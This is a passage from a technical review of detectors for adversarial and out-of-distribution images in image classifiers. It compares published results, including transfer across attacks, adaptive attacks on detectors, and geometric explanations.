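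These percentages assume that the p-values are independent, but they aren't, because each layer processes the output of the one before and the pairs reuse the same statistics. JTLA instead sets its threshold from the scores of ordinary images. Raghuram and colleagues also tried a method designed for dependent p-values and another that treats the statistics from all layers as one point and measures its distance from ordinary points. Fisher's method usually did as well or better.

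The layer pairs made almost no difference. On the CIFAR-10 network under PGD, average precision was 77.1% with the pairs and 77.3% without them. Average precision summarises what share of the alarms are real as the threshold is lowered to catch more attacks. Using many layers helped more. On an SVHN network under PGD, average precision was 73.8% with all layers and 63.5% with only the logits.

### Different final scores for the two kinds of input

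JTLA uses one final score for OOD inputs and another for adversarial inputs. For OOD inputs, it uses only the combined value for the predicted class ĉ:

OOD score = −ln q(ĉ)

For adversarial inputs, it also uses the highest combined value for any other class:

adversarial score = ln( max_{c≠ĉ} q(c) / q(ĉ) )

The second score is based on how attackers make adversarial examples. They alter an ordinary image from some class, so the result should still look fairly normal for that class but unusual for the predicted one. An OOD image has no such original class.

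Suppose the altered panda has a q of 0.0008 for "gibbon" and 0.12 for "panda". Its adversarial score is ln 150, or about 5.0. A house number labelled "gibbon" might also have a q of 0.0008 for that class, but no more than 0.001 for any other. Its OOD score is a high 7.1, but its adversarial score is 0.2. A defender who expects both kinds of input would therefore need to compute both scores. This is relevant to whether the two kinds share a property that one score can measure.

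Raghuram and colleagues tested both scores on adversarial inputs. The table gives the average precision with Fisher's method.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial score | CIFAR-10, OOD score | SVHN, adversarial score | SVHN, OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 1/255 per pixel | 77.1% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 70.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 96.6% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The adversarial score was better each time, by at most about 3 percentage points. Most of the evidence of an attack therefore came from the image being unusual for its predicted class. Average precision depends on how common attacked images are in the test set, so the rows do not show how much harder PGD was to detect than Carlini-Wagner.

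### Comparison with five other detectors

Raghuram and colleagues used MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 99.1%, 89.4% and 95.5%. They split each test set into five parts, fitted the detectors on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for every part. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The competing detectors were Mahalanobis distance, LID, deep nearest neighbours and two others:

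- Odds adds random noise to the input and measures how the logits change.
- Trust score compares the input's distances to the different classes.

Only the Mahalanobis and LID detectors learned from attacked images.

JTLA had the highest average precision in almost every test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Mahalanobis distance, Odds and deep nearest neighbours did well in some tests and badly in others, and LID did badly in nearly all of them. On MNIST, however, Odds and Trust score matched or slightly beat JTLA on several attacks.

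The main tests used the weakest version of each attack, including low-confidence Carlini-Wagner images, because smaller changes should be harder to notice. But high-confidence images can be harder to detect, as happened with LID. A further experiment varied the confidence setting from 0 to 22 and fitted the supervised detectors on PGD images instead. In that experiment, Odds did best on CIFAR-10, with JTLA second, and JTLA did best on SVHN. The Mahalanobis and LID detectors did poorly, but so did deep nearest neighbours, which, like JTLA, was fitted on clean data only. Fitting on clean data removes one cause of failure, but the detector still needs a statistic that responds to the new attack.

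JTLA was also faster than most of its competitors. One round of the CIFAR-10 experiment took less than 3 minutes with JTLA, compared with 12 for deep nearest neighbours, 15 for Mahalanobis distance, 50 for LID and 143 for Odds.

The OOD detection tests paired MNIST with notMNIST (letters in different fonts), CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, whose classes are new but similar in kind. Raghuram and colleagues left out LID and Odds, which were designed only for adversarial inputs. JTLA beat deep nearest neighbours and Trust score in every test but did not match Mahalanobis distance.

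The Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of learning from OOD images. To make the comparison fairer, Raghuram and colleagues fitted it on half of the OOD classes and tested it on the other half, adding images of random pixels to the test. This only partly removed the advantage, since learning from some house numbers helps a detector recognize others. The result still shows how much detection performance a defender can lose by fitting only on clean data when relevant OOD examples are available.

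### An adaptive attack on neighbour counts

Raghuram and colleagues also designed an attack on detectors that use nearest neighbours. The attacker knows the classifier completely but has only partial knowledge of the detector. Like Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on deep nearest neighbours, it replaces the neighbour counts with a smooth function, in this case a sum over ordinary images:

K_c(x′) = Σ_l Σ_{i in class c} exp( −d(f_l(x′), f_l(x_i))² / σ_l² )

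Here l runs over the layers, d is the distance between feature vectors, and σ_l sets how close an image must be to count at layer l. The attack then solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + λ · ( ln K_true(x′) − ln K_target(x′) )

This moves the image away from its original class and towards the target class at all layers at once. The target was the class the network rated second most likely, and a search found the smallest λ for which the attack succeeded.

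The results are mixed. Raghuram and colleagues plot them against the size of the change and don't give a single figure for how far detection fell. On CIFAR-10, JTLA remained among the best detectors. On SVHN, Odds had a higher average precision than JTLA. On MNIST, detection by the Fisher version of JTLA fell significantly as the changes grew, while the version based on distances between whole sets of statistics outperformed the other detectors. Raghuram and colleagues think this is because they had aimed the attack at the Fisher version. If so, the second version's success on MNIST is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack aimed directly at it.

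The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Its objective included the neighbour counts but not the likelihood ratios, the p-values or the final score. An attempt counted as successful once the defence's predicted class changed, even if the detector would still flag the image. The search used the smallest λ that changed the class, so it could stop before the neighbours looked normal. A much better test of JTLA would be an attack by outside researchers that targets the final score itself and counts as successful only if it also evades the detector.

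### Miller and colleagues' earlier clean-data detector

The idea behind JTLA's adversarial score appeared earlier in *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), which proposed that an attacked image should be "too atypical" of its predicted class and "too typical" of another. Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. The earlier detector models the density of each class's features instead of counting neighbours, and Miller and colleagues tested it only on attacks.

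In its basic form, the detector considers the predicted class and the other class whose density is highest at the input. It calculates the probabilities of these two classes from the densities, P, and from the network's output, Q. It then measures how much they disagree:

D = Σ_c P_c · ln( P_c / Q_c )

If the network gives "gibbon" 99% and "panda" 1%, but the densities give them 20% and 80%, D is about 3.2. If the two sets of probabilities match, D is zero. The best version models the features in pairs because an attack may disturb only a few of them. It also uses the layer where D is largest.

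On CIFAR-10, this version had an AUROC of 91.1% against an oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack. It caught 81% of the attacked images at a false positive rate of 12%. The supervised detector from Metzen and colleagues had caught the same share in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but with a false positive rate of 28%.

Miller and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, including its threshold. The attack used the usual objective plus a penalty for being detected. At best, about 25% of attempts both changed the label and avoided detection, with the detector's false positive rate at 14%. The oblivious attack had avoided detection 19% of the time at a slightly lower false positive rate, so knowing the detector seemed to help the attacker only a little.

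However, the informed attack used a crude search that changed one pixel and colour at a time by a fixed amount and kept each change that improved the objective. Such a search can easily miss solutions that require many pixels to change together. At one attack strength, more than 40% of the images that fooled the classifier also avoided the detector, but fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier at all. A standard Carlini-Wagner attack can fool an undefended classifier almost every time. The 25% figure therefore partly reflects the weakness of the search, and a gradient-based attack on the same detector might succeed much more often.

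## Why detectors fitted to one kind of abnormal input missed others

A defender can fit a supervised detector only on the attacks and foreign datasets available at the time. To test detectors on unfamiliar attacks, Ma et al. and Lee et al. fitted them on images from FGSM, the simplest attack, and then tested them on stronger ones. These attacks were oblivious, meaning they didn't try to evade the detector, so any failure came from the change of attack.

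### Fitted on FGSM, tested on other attacks

Ma and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 with three separate scores. In the table, "same" is the AUROC of a detector fitted on the attack used in the test, and "FGSM" is the AUROC of a detector fitted only on FGSM.

| Attack in the test | Dropout, same | Dropout, FGSM | Density, same | Density, FGSM | LID, same | LID, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
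| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 81.60% | 81.67% | 68.38% | 69.15% | 82.51% | 82.30% |
| BIM, continued past it | 97.32% | 2.65% | 98.70% | 89.71% | 99.78% | 91.61% |
| JSMA | 87.36% | 86.79% | 85.77% | 85.72% | 95.87% | 89.93% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.39% | 91.27% | 91.35% | 91.22% | 98.94% | 93.32% |

Most of the figures barely changed. LID lost 5 to 9 percentage points on three of the four attacks but remained the best score on all of them. Dropout uncertainty failed completely on the longer BIM attack, where its AUROC of 2.65% means the ranking was almost fully reversed.

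Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for LID and the bandwidth for density with a search that averaged the AUROC over all five attacks. They probably kept those settings here, in which case all five attacks had already influenced the detectors' settings.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on two network designs and three datasets. Their baseline combined kernel density with softmax confidence. The ResNet results were as follows:

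| Dataset and attack | Density and confidence, same | FGSM | LID, same | FGSM | Mahalanobis, same | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 82.3% | 16.2% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 81.1% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 55.9% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BIM | 83.7% | 68.9% | 96.9% | 55.8% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
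| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 80.2% | 57.8% | 72.0% | 63.2% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 77.4% | 73.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| SVHN, BIM | 66.2% | 43.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 89.7% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 67.3% | 95.7% | 72.2% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 76.6% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 92.2% | 86.7% |

Mahalanobis distance transferred best. Across both network designs, it lost less than 4 percentage points in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its AUROC on BIM never fell below 95%. LID lost less than 4 points in only 5 of the 18. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, its AUROC on BIM fell from 96.9% to 55.8%, which is close to guessing. Density and confidence again had the worst single result, with AUROC on BIM falling from 96.8% to 3.1% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

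Even the Mahalanobis detector had one serious failure. On the SVHN ResNet, its AUROC on DeepFool fell from 95.7% to 72.2% when the fitting data changed. On the SVHN DenseNet, the same change lowered its AUROC by less than 2 points, so a defender could not have predicted the failure from the attack alone.

### From attacks to OOD inputs

Lee and colleagues also used FGSM images to tune detectors for OOD inputs, since a defender may have no OOD examples. They tuned both their own detector and ODIN, the softmax-based detector they compared it with, this way. The table gives detection rates at 95% acceptance for the ResNets.

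| Trained on | OOD inputs | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 72.5% | 69.6% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
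| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 94.1% |

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the share of house numbers that the Mahalanobis detector missed rose from 8% to 58%. The drop in AUROC, from 98.4% to 84.4%, looks milder.

The DenseNets did much better. Their detection rates changed by little more than 1 percentage point in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was again CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where the rate fell from 82.5% to 62.2%.

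Lee and colleagues pointed out that their detector, tuned on FGSM adversarial examples, outperformed ODIN even when ODIN was tuned on OOD images. This was true in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the OOD inputs in the other three were house numbers. The house-number tests deserve more weight than those on TinyImageNet and LSUN, because the images in those two sets had resizing artefacts that made them easy to detect.

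These results are also the most relevant to joint detection. A defender who wants one detector for both kinds of input has to choose its settings once, but the high detection rates in the original comparison came from settings chosen separately for each OOD dataset.

### A score that changes direction

The collapse of dropout uncertainty has a simple explanation. With a single score u, logistic regression estimates the probability that an input is abnormal as

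p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·u + b)))

The constant b shifts the cut-off and the size of w sets how steeply p rises, but only the sign of w affects the order of the inputs, because it determines whether a high u counts as suspicious or reassuring. A detector with one score therefore has only two possible AUROCs on a given attack, and they add up to 100%. The two figures for dropout uncertainty on the longer BIM attack, 97.32% and 2.65%, add up to 99.97%. The score separated the images as well as before, but the detector's AUROC fell to 2.65% because w had the wrong sign.

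FGSM images tend to have higher uncertainty than clean ones, so fitting on them makes w positive. The longer BIM attack has the opposite effect, because it pushes images well past the decision boundary.

Softmax confidence seems to have caused the same reversal in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Their combined score had AUROCs of 96.8% and 3.1% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, which also add up to almost 100%. BIM raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, and a detector fitted on less confident FGSM images would count higher confidence as evidence that an image was normal. Density could have counteracted this, but it evidently had too little weight on that network.

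Flagging unusually low uncertainty as well as high would deal with this reversal, but it would miss attacked images whose uncertainty is typical. Such images may appear in an experiment from *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2021), a review that retested eight detectors, including the one that combines density and dropout uncertainty, on oblivious attacks. On MNIST, Aldahdooh and colleagues fitted that detector separately for each strength of a PGD attack. It caught 73.9% of the successful attacks when the attack could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1. At a distance of 1.5, it caught 0.04% and raised no false alarms.

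The fitting and test images were attacked at the same strength, so a change of attack doesn't explain the second result. For every attacked image, the fitting data contained one clean image and one noisy image, both labelled ordinary. A logistic regression that can't separate the groups does best by labelling everything ordinary, which would produce this pattern. The attacked images' scores had probably moved into the ordinary range, at least enough that a linear rule couldn't distinguish them.

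### Settings learned from one attack

Mahalanobis distance is less prone to reversal because a large distance normally indicates an abnormal input. A detector that uses it can still fail on new inputs if it gives most of the weight to the wrong layers.

Suppose a detector measures distances at an early layer and a late one. Among ordinary images, the two distances vary independently, and each is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Other groups of images have the same spread but different averages. FGSM images average 6 at the early layer and 1 at the late one. The linear combination that best separates them from ordinary images therefore weights the layers 6 to 1, and it works almost perfectly. Images of house numbers average 0 at the early layer and 3 at the late one. Their combined score averages 3, but the combined score of ordinary images has a standard deviation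 of √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1. If the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, it catches about 12% of the house numbers, compared with 91% for the late layer alone.

In real networks, different kinds of abnormal input are easier to detect at different layers. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, Lee and colleagues found that TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool images were often easier to detect from early layers than from the last one. FGSM images were so easy to detect, with an AUROC above 99%, that a regression fitted on them could do well without using every informative layer.

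Layer weights do not fully explain the OOD results, because ODIN has none and also got worse when tuned on FGSM. Its only two settings are the constant that divides the logits and the size of the step it applies to each image. Tuning them on FGSM reduced its detection of house numbers on the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% for plain softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis detector also applies a step, whose size Lee and colleagues tuned on FGSM. They did not test the step size and the layer weights separately, so either could have caused much of the detector's fall to 41.9%.

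### The size of the changes

A detector fitted on large changes may miss small ones. How much this affected the transfer tests depends on the size of the changes, which is unclear because Lee and colleagues list the average largest change per image without giving the pixel scale. For FGSM on the ResNets, that average is 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, FGSM would have moved every pixel by a quarter of the full range, a visible change.

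The figures more likely refer to normalised pixels. Before an image reaches a classifier, the program usually subtracts each colour's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which is often between 0.2 and 0.25. FGSM changes every pixel by the same preset amount, but the figure is 0.21 for all three DenseNets and 0.25 for all three ResNets. The two figures would differ in this way if the same change passed through two different normalisations. The actual change would then be about 0.05, or 13/255, still larger than the 8/255 common in later work.

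BIM was an easy test of transfer on either scale. Its largest change averaged 0.26 on the ResNets, almost the same as FGSM's, and both attacks use the same kind of step. The Carlini-Wagner results are better evidence of transfer because that attack's largest change averaged 0.08 on the CIFAR ResNets. The Mahalanobis detector fitted on FGSM had an AUROC between 86% and 97% on this attack across all six networks.

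The largest change to any pixel is only a rough guide to how easily an attack is detected, though. For DeepFool on the SVHN ResNet it averaged 0.62, more than twice the figure for FGSM, yet the Mahalanobis detector did worst on this attack. FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum amount, while DeepFool looks for the smallest overall change and so may change only a few pixels by its largest amount.

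Aldahdooh and colleagues showed the effect of attack strength more clearly by varying it within a single attack, FGSM, on CIFAR-10. They refitted LID for each strength, and it caught 53% of successful attacks at 8/255 per pixel, 81% at 16/255 and 94% at 32/255.

The review also includes a transfer test, on a detector called NSS. It describes an image by 18 statistics of local contrast, which tend to have regular values in natural images, and passes them to a classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it only on PGD attacks with a per-pixel limit, at six strengths. On MNIST it raised no false alarms, and its detection rates were as follows:

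| Attack on MNIST | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and PGD with a per-pixel limit, at every strength tested | 100% |
| PGD, Euclidean distance of 1 | 62.4% |
| PGD, Euclidean distance of 1.5 | 88.5% |
| PGD, Euclidean distance of 2 | 98.6% |
| DeepFool | 98.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, per-pixel version | 2.5% |
| JSMA | 0.01% |

The detector had learned to recognize slight noise across the whole image, so it missed JSMA entirely, even though a person would easily see the few pixels that JSMA changes.

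Even a detector fitted on clean data can catch strong attacks and miss weaker ones. The same review tested MagNet, which learns to reconstruct clean images and flags any image it reconstructs badly. On CIFAR-10, it caught 0.7% of FGSM images at a strength of 8/255, 3% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255.

### Detectors designed to work on unseen attacks

One response is to reduce the data needed to refit a detector. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, argued that new attacks appear faster than defenders can collect the tens of thousands of examples that most detectors need. They trained a network on many small tasks, each with a randomly chosen attack, so that it would learn to adapt from a few images. When a new attack appears, the defender fine-tunes the network on a handful of examples, but someone must first notice the attack and label those examples.

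In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that calculates 51 statistics from the image itself instead of using the classifier's features. Most describe the image's frequencies and the strength and direction of its edges, and one measures how far the image departs from a set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these statistics to decide whether the image is adversarial. The researchers took adversarial images from four sources (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection), fitted the detector on one source and tested it on the others.

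The best version, which uses decision trees, averaged about 95% accuracy on attacks it was not fitted to. For comparison, Yang and colleagues tested a detector that groups images by which of the network's units are active. Its accuracy was above 98% when it was fitted and tested on the same attack, but averaged 84% to 86% when the attacks differed.

FeatureLens had a different problem with transfer. One version, fitted on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, had an AUROC of 99.2% but an accuracy of 86.2%. Its score still separated ordinary from adversarial images almost completely, so most of the errors came from a badly placed threshold. Setting the threshold on ordinary images, for a chosen false positive rate, might have avoided many of these errors.

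Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial and clean images are linearly separable in their 51 statistics. The proof constructs a separate boundary for each image and its altered copy, so it does not show that a single boundary works for all images, which a detector needs.

The attacks in these tests targeted image classifiers and were not designed to evade FeatureLens. An attacker who knew about FeatureLens could try to keep the statistics it uses normal. Several of these statistics, such as the share of energy at high frequencies, change smoothly with the pixels, so an attack could include them in its objective.

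In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector against both unseen attacks and attackers who knew the detector. It protects a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text and can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The detector compares the image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and scenes, and summarises the results in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the matches change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network then classifies the summary.

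The detector was fitted on PGD and tested on four other attacks, using three datasets and three CLIP-style models. Its AUROC was between 90.1% and 99.8%. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with one of the models.

| Attack | Fitted on the same attack | Fitted on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks) | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| MI-FGSM (an iterated FGSM with momentum) | 98.6% | 95.1% |
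| Flow (bends the image instead of adding noise) | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 90.4% |

The loss was largest on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which resembles PGD less than MI-FGSM does. But the result on Flow is encouraging, because Flow bends the image, which is very different from what PGD does.

Plain softmax confidence, which needs no attacked images for fitting, did well in some comparisons and poorly in others. With the same model on Tiny-ImageNet, it had a higher AUROC than the PGD-fitted detector on all four unseen attacks. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, its AUROC on the Carlini-Wagner attack was 63%, compared with 93% for the new detector.

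Vashagh and Razavi-Far then adapted PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow attacks to the detector. Its average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. They also tested four older scores calculated from the same model's features, adapting the attacks to each. Nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density averaged between 69% and 75%, and LID about 65%. The new detector still did better than the older scores, but its AUROC fell far more when attacks were adapted to it than when only the type of attack changed. These results don't include the share of adapted attacks that still changed the label, so they do not show how often an attacker would both change the label and evade the detector.

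## Whether adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs share a property one score can measure

A detector with one score and one threshold can catch both adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs only if the score is abnormal for both. Softmax confidence doesn't meet this condition, because OOD images tend to lower it and strong attacks raise it. Feature-based detectors instead measure roughly how far an input is from the training data, which might be large for both.

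### The case for a shared property

The simplest argument for a shared property is that adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs are both rare in the training data. A collection of animal and vehicle photographs will almost never contain a house number or a photograph with exactly the noise pattern that an attack adds.

One geometric argument assumes that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes the surface's codimension, which is the number of dimensions in the whole space minus the number in the surface. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the surface had 30 dimensions, 3,042 independent directions would lead off it. A classifier learns only from images on the surface, so its decision boundaries can be correct on the surface but wrong a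 short distance away.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks move images off the surface on which normal images lie. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled. Because a program made every image, they knew the surface exactly and could search for the point on it closest to an attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the surface nearly at right angles. They found the same on handwritten digits, where they had to estimate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

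However, "off the surface" means different things for the two kinds of input. An altered cat photograph is slightly off the surface of natural images, very close to real photographs of cats. An ordinary photograph of a house number is on that surface, but in a part where the classifier has no training data. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) classifies an adversarial change as a covariate shift, which alters an image's appearance but not its class, and a new class as a semantic shift. A distance measured in pixels would be tiny for an adversarial change and large for a new class, so a joint detector needs the network to turn both into a large distance between features.

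### Which feature directions separate the inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, looked for the part of the features that does this. They were puzzled that the Mahalanobis score worked so well, since it assumes that all classes vary in the same way and the features of real networks do not. Their analysis splits the squared distance into one term per direction:

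d² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Here y_i is how far the input lies from the average along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the training images along that direction. The directions are ordered from most to least variable. Dividing by the variance makes the score very sensitive to directions in which ordinary images hardly differ.

Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, used images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, and separated the first 9 of the 512 directions from the rest.

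| Directions used | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

The first 9 directions contain everything the classifier needs. The other 503 are nearly useless for classification but detect house numbers as well as the full distance does. (The accuracy and AUROC columns use slightly different directions, because only the detection test subtracts the class averages first. A version that ignored classes throughout gave 93.9% with all the directions and with the last 503.)

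FGSM images also spread more widely than ordinary images along these low-variance directions. To test detection of attacks, Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped both the class averages and the first 9 directions from the score, and fitted the detector on the same attack used in the test. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, AUROC was slightly lower than with the original score, falling from 95.9% to 95.3% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 91.4% to 90.9% for DeepFool. The drop for DeepFool was larger on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, from 85.3% to 73.5%.

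This is the best evidence for a shared property. A likely explanation is that the network keeps some combinations of features almost constant for familiar images, and both new content and an attack that changes the label disturb them. An oblivious attack is optimized only to change the label, so its objective does not keep those combinations constant. An adaptive attack can include them in its objective.

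The pattern also depends on the data and the network. Ren and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they showed CIFAR-10 photographs to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The OOD images stood out in the 120 most variable directions and looked ordinary in the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested networks trained to compare images by distance, with characters from many alphabets as the ordinary data and handwritten letters and digits as the OOD data. For one of these networks, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 84.7% and Mahalanobis distance 80.3%.

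They tried to improve the detector by adding ODIN's softmax-based score to the version of the distance that ignores classes. This helped it detect an unfamiliar OOD dataset but hurt its detection of an unfamiliar attack. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, with the detector fitted on house numbers and tested on LSUN scenes, the AUROC rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. On the same network, with the detector fitted on FGSM attacks and tested on BIM attacks, it fell from 98.1% to 9.0%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

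### Which layers separate the inputs

Lee and colleagues reported that OOD images from LSUN and TinyImageNet and adversarial images made with DeepFool were often easier to detect from the early layers of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, so the layers do not divide neatly into some for attacks and others for OOD images. They did not say the same of house numbers, the fourth kind of input in their layer-by-layer plot.

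Two of the OOD datasets, LSUN and TinyImageNet, behaved more like DeepFool images than like house numbers. One possible reason is that early layers respond to fine texture. Attacks add unnatural pixel patterns, and shrinking the LSUN and TinyImageNet images left resizing artefacts. If so, the shared property is damage to the image's fine detail, which a clean photograph of a new object would not have. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

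### Adversarial examples on the surface

A score for distance from the surface would also miss adversarial examples that lie on it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for such examples in data whose location is known exactly. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from made no errors on 20 million new ones, but adversarial examples still existed on the spheres.

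They then ran an attack that found errors by moving each point along its own sphere, so the point stayed on the data surface and its true class never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so the misclassified points have exactly the same density as the others, and even a perfect measure of density in the input space could not flag them.

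Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be close by if there are any to speak of. In n dimensions, if the network is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. The proof covers only the spheres, and nobody knows the shape of the surface for real photographs.

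Stutz and colleagues found similar examples among real images. For each class, they trained a generative network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and then attacked the list instead of the pixels. This changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover. On handwritten digits, these images were closer to the estimated surface than ordinary adversarial examples were.

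Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary classifier mistakes that more training data would reduce. They therefore do little to undermine the view that standard attacks move images off the surface. But to flag them, a detector would have to recognise that the classifier is wrong about a normal-looking image.

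A more basic dispute concerns what attacks add to an image. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes that Ilyas and colleagues challenged the off-surface explanation in 2019 by showing that adversarial changes are features a model can learn from. On that view, an altered image is a reasonable input that contains evidence for the wrong class.

### Why an attacker can reach dense regions

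Even if every attack moved an image off the surface in pixel space, the image's features could still look ordinary, because a network maps many different images to almost the same features. For a small change δ to a CIFAR-10 image, the ResNet's penultimate features change by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix with 512 rows, one per feature, and 3,072 columns, one per pixel value. An attacker can therefore change the image in at least 2,560 independent directions while leaving all 512 features that the score uses approximately unchanged.

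The count does not measure how large a change the attacker needs, and a detector that uses several layers checks more features. But experiments show that attackers can reach dense regions. Even an oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack raised the kernel density of most CIFAR-10 images, and Borji's adaptive attack reduced a Mahalanobis detector's flag rate on heavily altered images from 100% to zero.

Nobody optimises natural photographs of new objects against the detector. A defender can measure how often their features fall far from the training data, but for adversarial images that frequency depends on what the attacker chose to minimise. A score may therefore be high for both kinds of input in a test with oblivious attacks, but stay high only for the out-of-distribution images once the attacker takes the score into account.

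### An altered cat is still a cat

Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs also call for different responses. A better classifier would correctly label a slightly altered photograph of a cat, but an animal classifier shown a house number can only reject it, because none of its labels are correct.

Chen and colleagues defined the problem so that an image altered without changing its meaning keeps both its label and its status as in-distribution or OOD. Under this definition, a detector is wrong if it flags an in-distribution image of a cat as OOD after such a change. They concluded from their experiments that common adversarial examples with small changes should count as in-distribution.

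Karunanayake and colleagues use separate names for the two aims. "Unified robustness" means using one method to deal with attacks on the classifier and with unaltered OOD inputs, either by detecting both or by making the classifier resist the attacks. "Robust OOD detection" means getting the OOD decision right even when someone has altered the image to change that decision. The two aims conflict over the altered cat:

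| Input | Joint detector | Robust OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Accept | Accept |
| Cat altered to get the label "dog" | Flag | Accept |
| House number | Flag | Flag |
| House number altered to look ordinary | Flag | Flag |

Accepting the altered cat image helps only if the classifier then labels it correctly, so robust OOD detection needs a robust classifier. A joint detector, by contrast, is meant to protect a classifier that is easy to fool.

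### Training a network to keep the two apart

Li, Chang and Chen (2025) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that treating altered images of known classes as OOD causes needless alarms. They cite the Mahalanobis detector as an example of this older approach. Their method, SaGD, retrains the network so that altered ordinary images stay close to unaltered ones in feature space.

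SaGD trains a network on images altered by an attack called Jitter, which adds random noise to its own objective so that the network does not adapt to one fixed kind of change. The loss pulls images of the same class together on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space. Training on attacked images tends to make the loss change sharply when the weights shift, so the optimiser searches for weights whose loss stays low under small shifts. SaGD then scores each input with the same neighbour distance that Sun and colleagues used.

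Li and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and six OOD datasets. In the attacked conditions, they changed each pixel value in both ordinary and OOD images by up to 8/255. ATD, an earlier defence, also trains on a separate collection of outlier images. The table gives detection rates at 95% acceptance.

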